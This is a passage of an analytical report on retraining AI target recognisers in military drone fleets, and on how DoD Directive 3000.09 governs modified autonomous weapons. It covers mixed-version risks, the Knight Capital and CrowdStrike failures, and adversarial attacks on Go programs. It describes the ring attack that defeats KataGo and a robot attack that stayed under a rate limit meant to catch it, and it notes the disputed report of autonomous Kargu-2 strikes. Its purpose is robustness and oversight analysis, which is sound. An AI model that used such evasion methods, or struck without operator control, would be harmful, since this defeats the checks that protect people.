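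*Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) states that other agents' updates can change an agent's expected return even if the game and the agent's own policy stay fixed. A frozen weapon's performance can therefore still change if other weapons in the fleet keep updating. *A Survey of Learning in Multiagent Environments* (2017) notes that if the other agents don't learn, the environment is stationary and single-agent methods are enough, even if the others act partly at random. Freezing the whole fleet therefore removes this source of unpredictability, although the weather and the enemy can still change.

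Numbered versions fall between these cases, because the fleet's own behaviour is stable between releases. If six types of weapon each get a new version once a month and the releases are evenly spaced, one type changes every five days. Releasing all six on the same day would give troops a month without changes, but they would have to get used to six changes at once, and any of the six could have caused a failure that day.

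Training data also become outdated when a partner's model changes. *Distributed Reinforcement Learning for Robot Teams* (2022) notes that past data reflect the policies the other agents had then. In the example, logs from before the partner's update would teach a new reconnaissance model that reporting still works 72 percent of the time. Suppliers can help by telling each other what they have changed, since according to *A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems* (2026), the effect of changing policies is stronger when agents know less about each other's policies. If the drone's developers had known about the partner's new cut-off, they could have adjusted their own software the same day.

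### Agents that meet unfamiliar partners

*A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) measured how much agents' performance depends on having a familiar partner. It trained pairs of agents together in a simple laser-tag game, repeated the training in separate runs, and then paired agents from different runs. On the smallest map, the average reward fell from 30.44 to 20.03, a loss of 34 percent. The loss was just over 60 percent on a larger map and 72 percent on the largest, where each agent could observe less of the game. In two other games, about gathering objects and finding a path, swapping partners did not reduce the reward, presumably because the agents didn't need to coordinate.

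Part of the loss came from the training method. When the researchers trained agents against a mixture of policies instead of a single partner, the loss fell to 5.5 percent on the smallest map and 15 percent on the largest. *Training Generalizable Collaborative Agents via Strategic Risk Aversion* (2026) reports a similar result for a game in which two chasers try to catch a runner. Agents that learned with one partner often relied on its efforts instead of doing their share, and they did much worse when either the partner or the runner changed. Agents trained to be more cautious about their partners did better after such changes but scored slightly lower with the original partner.

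Other studies found hardly any problem. In *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026), driving agents trained in five separate runs did about as well with agents from other runs as with copies of themselves. This may be because lanes and right-of-way rules already settle most of what drivers would otherwise have to work out together. *IPPO Learns the Game, Not the Team* (2025) found that agents with ordinary training coped with new teammates about as well as agents that had practised with a changing set of partners, although it cites earlier work in which agents' win rates could fall from 100 percent to zero with new teammates.

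The laser-tag losses are probably larger than those mixing would cause in weapons now in use. The results suggest that mixing does the most harm where success depends on a private convention, such as who goes left and who goes right. Two drones that search separate areas and never exchange data have no such convention. The experiments also swapped agents from independent runs, while successive versions of a weapon's model usually start from the same weights and probably resemble each other more. Many target recognisers learn nothing about teamwork and affect one another only through the reports they send and the thresholds other software applies to those reports.

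### Counting version combinations

In a fleet with six types of weapon, testers might want to check how each pair of types behaves together, which gives 6 × 5 / 2 = 15 pairs. If each type has three versions in service, each pair of types has 3 × 3 = 9 pairs of versions, or 135 in all. Assigning one version to every type gives $3^6 = 729$ possible configurations of the whole fleet. This assumes that all weapons of one type run the same version. During a staged release, a type may have any one, any two or all three versions in use, which makes seven possible mixtures per type and $7^6 = 117{,}649$ for the fleet.

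Each new version adds 15 pairs, because it can meet three versions of each of the five other types. If all six types get a new version every month, 90 new pairs appear each month. If testers wanted 3,000 clean trials for every pair, as they might for a single model, the initial 135 pairs would take 405,000 trials, or about 11 years at 100 trials a day.

The job is easier than these numbers make it look, because a trial with all six types in the air tests 15 version pairs at once. Covering all 135 pairs would take at least nine configurations, and mathematicians who study such designs have found sets of 12 that do it. With 3,000 trials of each, that makes 36,000 trials, which would take almost a year on the same range instead of 11 years. The 12 configurations can still miss a fault that needs a particular combination of three versions, and there are 540 such combinations.

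Designers can also cut the number of combinations. Allowing only two versions of each type in service, instead of three, reduces the version pairs from 135 to 60 and the configurations from 729 to 64. Even with three versions, if only four of the 15 pairs of types exchange data, testers can focus on 36 version pairs. Types that exchange no data can still affect each other, for example when one drone's attack scatters the convoy that another is tracking, but testers can identify the pairs most likely to cause trouble.

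### Knight Capital and the eighth server

On 1 August 2012 the American stockbroker Knight Capital lost more than $460 million after about 45 minutes of unintended trading. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the US Securities and Exchange Commission, attributes the trading to computers running different versions of the firm's software. Knight accepted the order without admitting or denying its findings.

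Knight's routing software split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. The firm wrote new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme due to start on 1 August, and the code reused a flag, a yes-or-no marker attached to an order. Years earlier the same flag had switched on a function called Power Peg, which Knight stopped using in 2003 but left on the servers. In 2005 Knight moved the code that signalled to Power Peg that an order was complete, and didn't test the function again.

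From 27 July, Knight installed the new code on its eight servers in stages. A technician missed one of them, and nobody checked. The staged release couldn't reveal the mistake because customers' orders for the programme didn't start arriving until 1 August. Seven servers then handled them correctly. On the eighth, the flag activated Power Peg, which kept sending orders because it received no signal to stop. The server turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks.

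Staff tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the seven servers that were working. The incoming orders still carried the flag, so all eight servers now ran Power Peg, and the losses grew faster. From 8:01 that morning, 89 minutes before the market opened, an internal system had sent 97 e-mails that mentioned a Power Peg error, but Knight hadn't designed them as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. The SEC concluded that a simple second check of the installation could have prevented the event. Knight agreed to pay $12 million to settle the charges (SEC 2013).

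A fleet of weapons that run different software versions could fail even if each version passes its tests on its own. Suppose two kinds of drone share a one-bit message called "confirmed". In the old software, it means that an operator has approved the target. The developers of a new version reuse it to mean that a thermal camera agrees with the visual one. Each version works properly with others of its kind, but a drone with the old software that receives the message from a newer one would treat a thermal match as human approval.

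### One version everywhere

A force can avoid these problems by running the same release on every weapon of a type. That leaves 15 pairs to test and a single configuration, but a fault in a release then reaches every weapon of that type at once.

Suppose each version of a model has a 10 percent chance of containing a fault that makes it useless against the enemy's next disguise. If 1,000 drones all run one version, there is a 10 percent chance that all of them will be useless. If a third of the fleet runs each of three versions with independent faults, the chance that all three versions fail is 0.1³, or 1 in 1,000, but the chance that at least one fails rises to 27 percent. The expected loss is 100 drones either way. Mixing versions makes losing the whole fleet less likely and losing part of it more likely, a trade most commanders would probably prefer.

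Successive versions of a model may fail together because they share most of their training data, and often their starting weights. If three versions each have a 10 percent risk of failure and fail independently, the chance that the entire fleet fails is 0.1 percent. If half of that 10 percent risk comes from a fault that all three share, the chance rises to about 5 percent, or 50 times as high. Versions trained separately may still behave alike. *PopGen* (2026) describes a test in which pairs of agents had to meet at one of four landmarks, using four policies trained from different random starting points. On average the four policies covered only 2.8 landmarks, and in one of five experiments all four chose the same one.

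Shared faults can also defeat a cross-check. A force might allow a strike only when two drones agree on the target. If each drone mistakes a certain trailer for a tank 5 percent of the time, and their errors are independent, both will make the mistake 0.25 percent of the time. But two drones that run the same version of the model and see nearly the same picture might both make it almost 5 percent of the time, in which case the second drone adds very little protection.

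In July 2024, a single faulty release from CrowdStrike, an American cybersecurity company, crashed the Windows computers that received it. *The worst IT catastrophe ever hit less than 1% of all Microsoft* (Doan and Day, 2024) puts the number of affected devices at 8.5 million. CrowdStrike's Falcon software runs on customers' computers and receives frequent data files about new methods of attack. The company released the faulty file at 04:09 UTC on 19 July and withdrew it 78 minutes later (CrowdStrike, *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)*, 2024).

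According to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), the file's format defined 21 inputs, but the software supplied only 20. Four earlier releases had worked because they accepted any value for the 21st input, so the software never had to read it. The new file required a specific value, and the attempt to read the missing input crashed the machine. The program that checked files before release also assumed 21 inputs, so it did not catch the mismatch.

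Customers could stay one or two releases behind on the main software but not on the data files, so even a customer who deliberately ran several versions got the same faulty file on all of them. Withdrawing the file protected computers that had not yet connected but didn't repair the ones that had crashed. It took until 29 July for about 99 percent of the Windows installations to come back online. CrowdStrike then began releasing these files in stages, with a waiting period between stages, and let customers decide when and where to accept them.

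Neither company's failure involved retraining. Knight's software did not use machine learning, as far as the SEC's order describes it, and CrowdStrike says the faulty content was separate from the learned models in its product. The cases are evidence about how organisations distribute changes. A weapons force would have the same trouble getting files onto the right machines, and nobody can find the equivalent of a missing input by reading a recogniser's weights.

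### An enemy who answers each update

*Online Change-point Detection for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that an opponent's change of policy makes an agent's environment non-stationary, just as a teammate's does. When both sides adapt, they can cycle through the same strategies. *Dealing with Non-Stationarity in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) uses rock-paper-scissors as an example. If one player favours paper, the other learns to play scissors, the first changes in response, and so on, without either getting better at the game.

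Suppose a weapon's detector can rely on either the outline of a tank (feature A) or the heat of its engine (feature B), and the enemy can mask only one of these at a time. The force needs 2 days to field a new version of the detector after the enemy changes the mask, and the enemy needs 5 days to change the mask after a new version appears.

| Step | Detector relies on | Enemy masks | Does the detector work? | How long it lasts |
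|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | Yes | 5 days, until the enemy masks A |
| 2 | A | A | No | 2 days, until the force switches to B |
| 3 | B | A | Yes | 5 days, until the enemy masks B |
| 4 | B | B | No | 2 days, until the force switches to A |

After step 4 the situation is the same as in step 1. The detector works 10 days in every 14, or 5 in 7. In general, if the force takes $D$ days to respond and the enemy takes $E$, the detector works for a fraction

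$$\frac{E}{E + D}$$

of the time. Cutting the force's response from 2 days to 1 raises this from 71 to 83 percent. If instead the enemy learns to respond in 2 days, it falls to 50 percent. The force may be able to shorten its response without faster training, because step 1 needs the same model as it did a fortnight earlier. If engineers kept that version and can reinstall it in half a day, the detector works 91 percent of the time. The enemy can keep his old netting too, of course.

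A force could also avoid this cycle by giving half its drones a detector for A and half a detector for B, so that half of them work whichever feature the enemy masks. This is better than switching if the enemy responds faster than the force does. If the force takes 2 days to respond and the enemy takes 5, the share of drones that work is 21 percentage points lower on average than with switching, but it never drops to zero. Using both features in every drone would be better still, until the enemy finds a way to mask both.

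Real contests have more than two features, and a side that concentrates on its current opponent can lose skill against others. *Territory Paint Wars* (2026) describes two agents trained against each other in a competitive game, one of which was occasionally tested against an opponent that moved at random. Its win rate against the random opponent fell from 73.5 percent after 8,000 games to 21.6 percent after 12,000. Throughout the decline, the two agents still won about half of their games against each other, so those results did not reveal the problem. A force that constantly retrains against one enemy's disguises could likewise get worse at recognising ordinary vehicles, and its results in that enemy's sector might not show the decline.

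*Program-Level Adversarial Co-Adaptive Self-Play for Robotic Security* (2026) describes agents that took turns revising programs to attack and defend a humanoid robot. Without a defence in place, attacks disrupted 30 of 40 missions. With attack and defence both active, the robot reached its goal in only 25 of 120 runs. Defences stopped particular attacks, but the attackers adapted. For example, after the defenders limited how fast the robot's reported progress could change, a later attack falsified that progress slowly enough to stay within the limit.

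### Attacks on superhuman Go programs

The board game Go offers some of the clearest measurements of how far retraining helps against an opponent who looks for weaknesses. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, which plays far better than any human. They left KataGo unchanged and trained a second program only to beat it. The attacker won more than 97 percent of games against KataGo at superhuman settings, after training with less than 14 percent of the computing power used to train KataGo. Amateurs can beat the attacker, but it defeats KataGo by luring it into forming a ring of stones that KataGo fails to protect from capture.

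The same attack worked, without further training, on other strong Go programs. Human experts could also learn it and win without a computer's help. Programs from different developers shared a fault, so a force that buys from several suppliers in order to get independent models may not get them.

KataGo's developer responded by adding positions with such rings to the training data. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) found in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* that the retrained program no longer lost to the original attacker. But when they trained the attacker further, its win rate rose again from zero to as much as 92 percent. Then, in each of nine rounds, they retrained KataGo against the latest attacker and trained a new attacker against the retrained program. The table gives the attackers' win rates. The search column gives the number of positions the defending program examined before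 each move, and 64 are enough for superhuman play.

| Defending program | Attacker | Search | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo of 2022, not retrained against the attack | Original | 4,096 | 97% |
| Retrained, December 2023 | Updated | 4,096 | 65% |
| Same | Same | 65,536 | 27% |
| Retrained further, May 2024 | Updated again | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds | Attacker from the last round | 65,536 | 42% |
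| After nine rounds | New attacker, trained separately | 512 | 81% |
| Same | Same | 4,096 | 4% |

Retraining clearly made attacks harder, and extra search generally helped the defender. The 27 percent figure, from the researchers' summary *Beyond the Board*, is a large improvement on 97. But none of the defended programs held out against every new attacker. Over the nine rounds, each retrained program could usually beat all the earlier attackers, probably because its training data still included their games. The new attackers won with variations on the ring that a human would find no harder to handle than the original. Using a different type of neural network from KataGo's didn't remove the weakness.

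How much a repair covers makes an enormous difference to how long such a contest lasts. *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (2026) compares repairs that stop a single attack with repairs that stop a whole family. Suppose an enemy has 100 possible disguises and the force discovers one at random each time, sometimes one it has already dealt with. If each repair covers only the disguise in question, the expected number of discoveries before all 100 are covered is

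$$100\left(1 + \tfrac{1}{2} + \cdots + \tfrac{1}{100}\right) \approx 519$$

If the disguises form ten equal families and each repair covers a whole family, the number is about 29. In Go, training against one kind of ring did not reliably protect against the next, so those repairs were closer to the first case.

The computing power needed for each round is more encouraging for the defender. Training the attackers in the nine-round contest took 18 times as much as retraining the defender. If that ratio carried over to response times, with $E = 18D$, the formula above would give a detector that works 95 percent of the time. It may well not carry over, but Tseng and colleagues also concluded that defending against any fixed attack takes little computing power. Retraining could therefore keep a weapon useful most of the time, though it would still be vulnerable to new attacks.

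Some differences between Go and war make attacks easier in Go, and others make them easier in war. The attackers could run KataGo's network on any position and play as many games as their computing power allowed. An enemy can do something similar with a captured drone or an open-source model, but testing a disguise in the field may mean losing a truck. On the other hand, a Go player can only place a stone or pass, while an enemy can try paint, nets, smoke, decoys and much else. Most target recognisers, unlike KataGo, are also far from superhuman. No later study appears to have produced a Go program that withstands newly trained attackers.

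### Whether updating makes a fleet more complex and tightly coupled

In Perrow's terms, updates might make a fleet both more interactively complex and more tightly coupled, and so more prone to accidents that nobody can foresee. There is a fairly strong case that they add complexity when weapons share data. With three versions of each type in service, there are nine times as many version pairs between types as with one, and a new score scale or a reused flag can connect parts that engineers thought were separate. Operators can't easily see these connections. One part of Knight's system recorded that the customers' orders were complete, but the routing software never received that information. Like the operators at Three Mile Island, Knight's staff misunderstood what the system was doing, and their response made things worse.

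But Knight Capital's failure was partly due to old code that the firm had neither removed nor retested. An update that deletes an unused function or corrects a known fault reduces unplanned interactions. A force that refuses all updates keeps its known faults in every weapon. It may still have mixed versions, because drones built this year may carry a different frozen model from those built last year. Refusing updates does give troops time to learn how their particular mixture behaves.

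Coupling depends more on how a force releases an update than on how often it retrains. CrowdStrike's data files went to every connected computer within 78 minutes, which left customers almost no time to react. Computers that were switched off escaped by luck, and a deliberate delay can provide the same protection. If a few test machines had loaded the file at once and the rest had waited two hours, the crashes would have been visible before most customers were at risk. A force could similarly deliver a new model to its drones and have it activate a day later unless someone cancels it. In the example with the tyre-covered tanks, the drones would miss 30 more tanks during that day. The delay also helps only if someone is watching for problems. Knight had 89 minutes and 97 e-mails in which to notice its error, but no one was watching.

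Activating each update on all weapons at the same time would also prevent some mixtures of versions. Weapons could also check each other's version numbers before they cooperate, but this adds another component that can fail. If a few drones miss an update, the others may not work with them during an attack, although rejecting a message like "confirmed" is the safer error.

There appear to be no public measurements of mixed-version weapon fleets, so the size of the problem is unknown. The nearest evidence is from games such as laser tag, where the loss from playing with unfamiliar partners ranged from nothing to 72 percent. A force could collect better data by recording the versions used in each mission and the outcome, but it would need many missions. If 2,000 joint missions a day were spread evenly over 135 version pairs, each pair would take about 200 days to reach 3,000 missions, and with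 monthly updates most of those versions would have left service by then.

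## When the Pentagon's 2023 directive requires a new senior review

A force that retrains its weapons every month could end the year with models very different from the ones its leaders approved. For American weapons, the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), determines whether those leaders have to approve the weapon again. The directive is fairly clear about new targets and new missions. It is much less clear about new model weights, because it does not mention machine learning or retraining and uses the word "training" only to refer to the training of people.

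### Who approves a weapon, and when

Unless an exemption applies, an autonomous weapon needs approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding (paragraph 1.2.c). The first approval comes from the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff (the second-highest-ranking officer in the US armed forces). For the second, the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces the under secretary for research and engineering. Formal development starts at Milestone B, the decision to begin detailed engineering, in the largest programmes, and after a preliminary design review in others.

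In the first review, the officials examine the design and the plans. They have to verify, for instance, that the weapon will finish an attack within the time and area its commander intended, and that if it can't, it will stop or ask an operator. They also check that the design accounts for risks to people and objects that aren't targets. In the second review, they examine results, including those from tests under realistic conditions against possible enemy action.

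Both times, the officials must be satisfied that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. The phrase has no formal definition. Just Security cites a 2016 statement at the United Nations in which the United States described the vagueness as deliberate, because the right level depends on where and how the weapon operates. That may be sensible, but it makes it hard to tell whether an update has reduced human judgment below the level the officials accepted.

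### Exempt weapons

Four groups of weapons don't need the senior review (paragraph 1.2.d):

- semi-autonomous weapons, as long as they have no mode in which the department intends them to act autonomously;
- autonomous weapons that defend crewed vehicles, ships and aircraft, or bases with people in them, against sudden or massed attacks, if an operator supervises them and they attack only equipment;
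- operator-supervised autonomous weapons that protect uncrewed vehicles and vessels, again by attacking only equipment;
- autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic means, such as some forms of jamming, against equipment.

The 2023 directive exempts more kinds of weapons from senior review than its predecessor, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012). The earlier directive had no exemption for weapons that protect uncrewed vehicles, and it exempted defences on the base or platform itself but not networked ones some distance away.

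The exemption probably matters more than any other part of the directive for a gun that shoots down drones over an air base. New drone designs appear constantly, so the gun's developers might retrain its recognition model every week. None of these updates needs senior review, however much the weights change, as long as the gun keeps the same role. The services must still document that a weapon qualifies for an exemption, before formal development and again before fielding.

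The directive does not cover unarmed vehicles. If the Navy's mine-hunting vehicles in Project AMMO carry no weapons, the directive imposes no obligations on the project, which is the American retraining programme with the best public record.

### The rule for modified versions

A modified version of an approved autonomous weapon has to go through both stages of review again if it differs substantially in its system algorithms, intended missions, intended operating environments, intended targets, or the countermeasures the department expects from the enemy, and if that difference puts it "outside the scope of what was previously approved" (paragraphs 1.2.c(2) and 4.1.a). It is unclear how this would work for a software update, which has no preliminary design review and may go from training to installation within days.

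The directive's one-page flowchart reduces the test to whether the weapon is substantially different from what the officials approved. The longer wording matters when they approved something broad. Suppose they approved a drone for attacking military vehicles when its developers had trained it only on tanks. Training it to recognise army lorries would substantially change what it attacks, but the new version would arguably stay within the approval. Someone who used only the flowchart might send it for a new review. How broadly officials word their approvals is not public.

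The comparison is with the weapon that the officials approved and not with the previous version, so small changes can add up. Suppose each weekly update reverses the model's answer to "tank or not" on a random 1 percent of a fixed set of pictures. After $n$ updates, the share of pictures on which the current version disagrees with the approved one is, on average,

$$D_n = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(1 - 0.98^{\,n}\right)$$

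The share of answers that differ from the approved version grows more slowly than $n$ percent because a second change to a picture's answer restores the original. It reaches 9 percent after 10 updates and about 33 percent after a year. Suppose officials considered a 10 percent change substantial. A reviewer who compared each version with the previous one would find a 1 percent change every week and never ask for a new review, while a reviewer who compared it with the approved version would ask for one at the twelfth update. Real updates don't change answers at random. They may keep changing the answers for the same few borderline pictures, which would keep the total small, or they may all push answers in one direction. The directive gives neither a threshold nor a way to measure the difference, and a new senior approval presumably makes the newly approved version the baseline.

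Somebody also has to notice that a review is due. The service that owns the weapon submits it to the under secretary for policy. A working group of officials from across the department can advise whether a weapon needs the review, but only if the service asks. Human Rights Watch (2023) called for more clarity about who decides. The problem is worse for updates, because the directive requires exemptions to be documented for new weapons but not for modified versions. If a service decides 52 times a year that the latest version falls within the old approval, the directive doesn't require it to record any of those decisions, although a well-run programme presumably would.

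Oddly, the rule can also subject a force that retrains its weapon after the enemy adapts to more scrutiny than one that leaves its weapon unchanged. If the enemy starts covering its tanks with tyres, a drone with a frozen model gets worse at recognising them, but on a literal reading it needs no new review because nobody has modified it. If the developers retrain the model to recognise tanks with tyres, they have made a modified version with different expected countermeasures, which might need a new review. Monitoring duties elsewhere in the directive partly make up for this.

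### What the 2012 text lacked

Accounts of the 2023 revision mostly stressed continuity. The department's own news article, *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (Garamone, 2023), reported that the core had not changed, and Human Rights Watch agreed that the revision was not radical. Breaking Defense's *DoD’s clarified AI policy flashes ‘green light’ for robotic weapons* (2023) noted that the text had grown from 15 pages to 24, with additions that included ethical principles, the flowchart and the working group. Scharre (2023), who led the group that drafted the original, called the revision the first major update since 2012, and "major" is the better description for weapons that change after fielding.

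| Subject | 2012 text | 2023 text |
|---|---|---|
| Modified version of an approved autonomous weapon | No rule on when it needs a new review | New review if it differs substantially and falls outside the approval |
| Tests after a software change | Regression test of critical safety features | Test of the same features by the best available methods |
| Monitoring in service | No requirement | The owner must watch for changes that call for more testing |
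| Reprogramming | No requirement | Tests must confirm that engineers can do it rapidly |
| Artificial intelligence | No provisions | Ethical principles and tests of robustness |
| Waiver for urgent need | Cannot cover the legal review | No such exception |

The 2012 text was slightly stricter in that it required tests after "any further changes". The 2023 text refers to "appropriate" tests and leaves more to the Pentagon's operational test office. It also drops the term "regression test" but keeps the purpose.

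### What "system algorithms" could mean

The first of the five grounds for a new review, a substantial change to the "system algorithms", is the hardest to apply to a learned model, $y = f(x; w)$, where $w$ is the model's weights. If the term means the complete rule that turns a picture into a score, it includes $w$, so every retraining changes the algorithms and the remaining question is whether the change is substantial. But the term might mean only the formula and the procedure that fits the weights. Ordinary retraining changes neither, so a force could retrain a model for ten years without this ground applying.

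The department doesn't appear to have published an official interpretation of whether changing a model's weights makes it a new algorithm, and the directive's text supports both readings. Testers must confirm that engineers can quickly reprogram a weapon's "autonomy algorithms" with new input data. If new data can reprogram an algorithm, the algorithm presumably includes whatever the data change, which in a learned model is the weights. But the same requirement suggests that the department expects frequent changes, so it would be strange to treat every reprogramming as a new algorithm.

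The first reading seems better, because the word "substantially" already keeps it from covering every update. It does need a sensible measure of how much has changed, and the number of altered weights is not one. In many common kinds of network, engineers could double every weight and bias feeding into one layer and halve every weight leading out of it without changing any score. But a slight shift in the weights can move a whole class of vehicles across the tracker's lock-on threshold. A reviewer would learn more by checking how often the old and new versions disagree on the same recordings, and what the recordings show when they do.

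A supplier who adopts the procedure reading can plan to release new versions regularly after a single approval. If the Pentagon later adopts the weights reading, troops may turn out to have used some versions that the approval did not cover.

### Duties that apply without a new review

An update that falls within an earlier approval, or that is made to an exempt weapon, must still meet the directive's testing requirements. After a weapon has passed its first operational tests, any further change must be tested appropriately to ensure that critical safety features have not got worse (paragraph 3.c). This requirement also applies to semi-autonomous weapons. It presumably covers retrained models, since replacing the weights changes the system.

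The more demanding tests depend on the weapon's "operating states". Testers have to look for new ones, and the test office can order extra tests for each new or revised state. If the possible moves between states change, it can order new operational tests of the whole weapon. Take a drone that can be searching, tracking or attacking. Writing 1 for a move it can make and 0 for one it can't, with the current state in the rows and the next state in the columns, gives

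$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 & 0 \\ 1 & 1 & 1 \\ 0 & 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The drone can go from searching to tracking but not straight from searching to attacking. If the matrix uses ones and zeros to show which moves are possible, retraining the drone's recogniser doesn't change it. But if the entries are probabilities, retraining can change the matrix a great deal. With a farm trailer in view, for example, the old version might move from searching to tracking 2 percent of the time and the new version 40 percent. The directive defines the matrix by the weapon's "ability" to move between states, which fits the ones and zeros better. If testers interpret it that way, retraining the recogniser will seldom lead to new tests of the whole weapon, even when it makes the weapon go after different objects.

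The owner of a weapon must also provide for monitoring to identify when a change in the weapon's design or surroundings calls for more testing (paragraph 3.d). For weapons that need senior approval, the officials must verify before fielding that a monitoring regime can identify and address changes in the environment, the data inputs and the way troops use the weapon (paragraph 4.1.d(2)). Together, these provisions cover distribution shift and behavioural drift. They might also cover changes in a partner weapon, which the rule for modified versions does not obviously cover. For example, a reconnaissance drone might start sending different reports to a munition that nobody has modified.

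Finally, the directive requires that weapons be changeable. Every system with AI must undergo reprogramming tests (paragraph 3.b), and before fielding, senior officials need proof that the weapon can be changed (paragraph 4.1.d(3)). The directive doesn't specify how many days count as rapid reprogramming. A force may still freeze a model, but a weapon with its weights stored on a chip that can't be rewritten would probably fail the test.

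The department can require proof that engineers are able to correct a weapon within a week and then require two rounds of senior review before troops may use the correction. These requirements are consistent because the ability to make a change doesn't include permission to use it. How soon troops can use a correction may therefore depend on how reviewers interpret the word "substantially".

### Five updates

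Suppose the senior officials have approved a loitering munition that attacks tanks without further input from an operator. They approved it with a frozen recogniser, for use on temperate farmland against an enemy who uses netting and smoke. The table applies the rule to four updates of this weapon and one update of a different, semi-autonomous drone. The answers are interpretations, because no official decision on such a case appears to be public.

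| Update | New review if "algorithms" includes the weights? | New review if it means the learning procedure? | Other grounds for a review |
|---|---|---|---|
| New pictures of the approved tanks | Only if the model's behaviour changes a great deal | No | A new environment, if the pictures prepare it for one |
| A new class of target, mobile radars | Probably | No | New intended targets |
| Retraining against inflatable decoys | Only if the model's behaviour changes a great deal | No | Countermeasures unlike those in the approval |
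| Adding on-board learning | Yes | Yes | None needed |
| Weekly retraining of a semi-autonomous drone | No, exempt | No, exempt | An autonomous mode, if the update adds one |

**New pictures of an approved target.** If engineers add photographs of the same tanks at dusk, the missions, targets and enemy stay the same, and a new review is unlikely. Desert photographs make a review more likely, because they suggest that the force plans to use the munition somewhere the officials never considered. Even the dusk update, however, might make the new version mistake ambulances for tanks. That wouldn't count as a change of target, because the rule refers to *intended* targets and the force still intends to attack only tanks. Unless reviewers count the new weights as a substantially different algorithm, only the testing and monitoring duties would catch the problem.

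Adding a new target class, such as mobile radars, is the clearest case for a new review. Radars may stand beside civilian buildings, so attacking them poses different risks to bystanders, which the officials haven't examined. The case for review is the same whether the radars are added through new weights or through an entry in a target library. A new model of tank would probably fall within an approval for tanks, but not within one that names particular tank models.

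**Retraining against decoys.** Suppose a munition was approved on the assumption that the enemy would use netting and smoke, and the enemy then buys inflatable tanks. Inflatables are arguably a different countermeasure, which would support a review. But the directive's definition of a failure includes failures caused by decoys, and rapid reprogramming is meant to correct unintended behaviour. The requirement for rapid reprogramming would achieve very little if every new decoy required two reviews. A sensible compromise is to treat a correction as covered by the existing approval when it makes the weapon more selective about its approved targets, and as a possible new weapon when it needs a different sensor or new rules of attack.

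**On-board learning.** Replacing a frozen recogniser with one that learns in flight adds a learning procedure that the approved weapon didn't have. That is a substantial change to the algorithms on either reading, so it needs a review. The directive doesn't prohibit such a weapon. If the weights are part of the algorithms, though, the munition could in theory change enough during a flight to fall outside its approval, when nobody can hold a review. The officials would more likely approve the starting weights, the learning procedure and its limits together, and treat everything the munition learns within those limits as part of the design. Gregory Allen of CSIS has proposed approving the update process in advance for retrained models too. The duty to test further changes would still be difficult to meet, because no one can test the new weights before the munition uses them.

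**Weekly retraining of a semi-autonomous drone.** The drone is exempt from the senior review because its operator selects every target, so its developers can replace the model every week as long as they test each version. But the model still influences whom the force attacks, because the operator often chooses among the objects the model highlights.

The exemption depends on how the force intends to use the drone, which can differ from what the drone can do. Just Security describes a dispute over the Kargu-2, a Turkish drone that appeared in a 2021 UN report on the civil war in Libya. Some analysts concluded that the drone had attacked retreating forces there autonomously, without a data link to an operator. Its manufacturer, STM, disputes this and maintains that an operator carries out the entire strike mission. Under the directive, American commanders must prevent such autonomous use unless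 the senior officials have approved it. If an update switches on an autonomous mode, the drone needs its first senior review even if its weights don't change.

According to Just Security, there are no reports that the United States has authorised an offensive weapon to operate with full autonomy, so most of the retraining that American forces do for weapons may involve semi-autonomous ones.

### Reviews and waivers on the public record

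It isn't publicly known whether any weapon has completed the senior review. A 2019 Congressional Research Service report, quoted by Human Rights Watch, found no weapon known to have gone through it. This doesn't mean that no weapon had needed the review, because the department might have kept one secret. When campaigners asked about this at a briefing in January 2023, a defence official replied that he couldn't comment on individual weapons.

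DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* reported in June 2026 that the department had still disclosed little about how it applies the review. The same month, a Pentagon official stated that the department's AI technologies "do not autonomously select or strike targets", according to a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. If that is accurate, the rule for modified versions may not apply to any fielded weapon with a learned recogniser, because it covers only changes to an approved autonomous weapon. The first cases could come from projects now in development. Just Security mentions Project Whiplash, an effort to build armed autonomous jet skis.

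The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review "in cases of urgent military need" at the request of any of the three under secretaries or the vice chairman (paragraph 4.2). The provision sets no time limit. It also omits the 2012 text's ban on waiving the legal review, but the services' general duty to conduct legal reviews appears in a separate part of the directive that the waiver provision doesn't cover.

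A waiver would suit an update that falls outside the existing approval but that troops need within days, such as a correction for an entirely new kind of disguise. AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*, an unofficial copy of the law in a collection of AI policies, now requires the secretary of defense to notify the congressional defence committees within 30 days of issuing a waiver. The notice must give the reason for the waiver, its expected duration and a description of the weapon or technology, and it must be unclassified, though it may have a classified annex. The requirement will also apply to any successor to the directive.

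The same law adds legal reviews to the reports Congress already requires on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. Neither duty clearly covers a service's own conclusion that a modified weapon is allowed under an earlier approval. A service that is unsure about an update therefore has some incentive to reach that conclusion rather than request a waiver, which would bring the update to Congress's attention.

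### The 2026 order to update the directive

President Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 on 5 June 2026. It gave the department 90 days, until 3 September, to issue an updated directive and requires a review of the directive every year to keep pace with AI. No updated version appears to have become public by early December, though an unpublished one could exist. According to the Bloomberg report, the Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine in April 2026 without announcing it, and the current doctrine is not public. However, the 2012 and 2023 versions of the directive were cleared for public release, and suppliers would find an unpublished policy difficult to follow.

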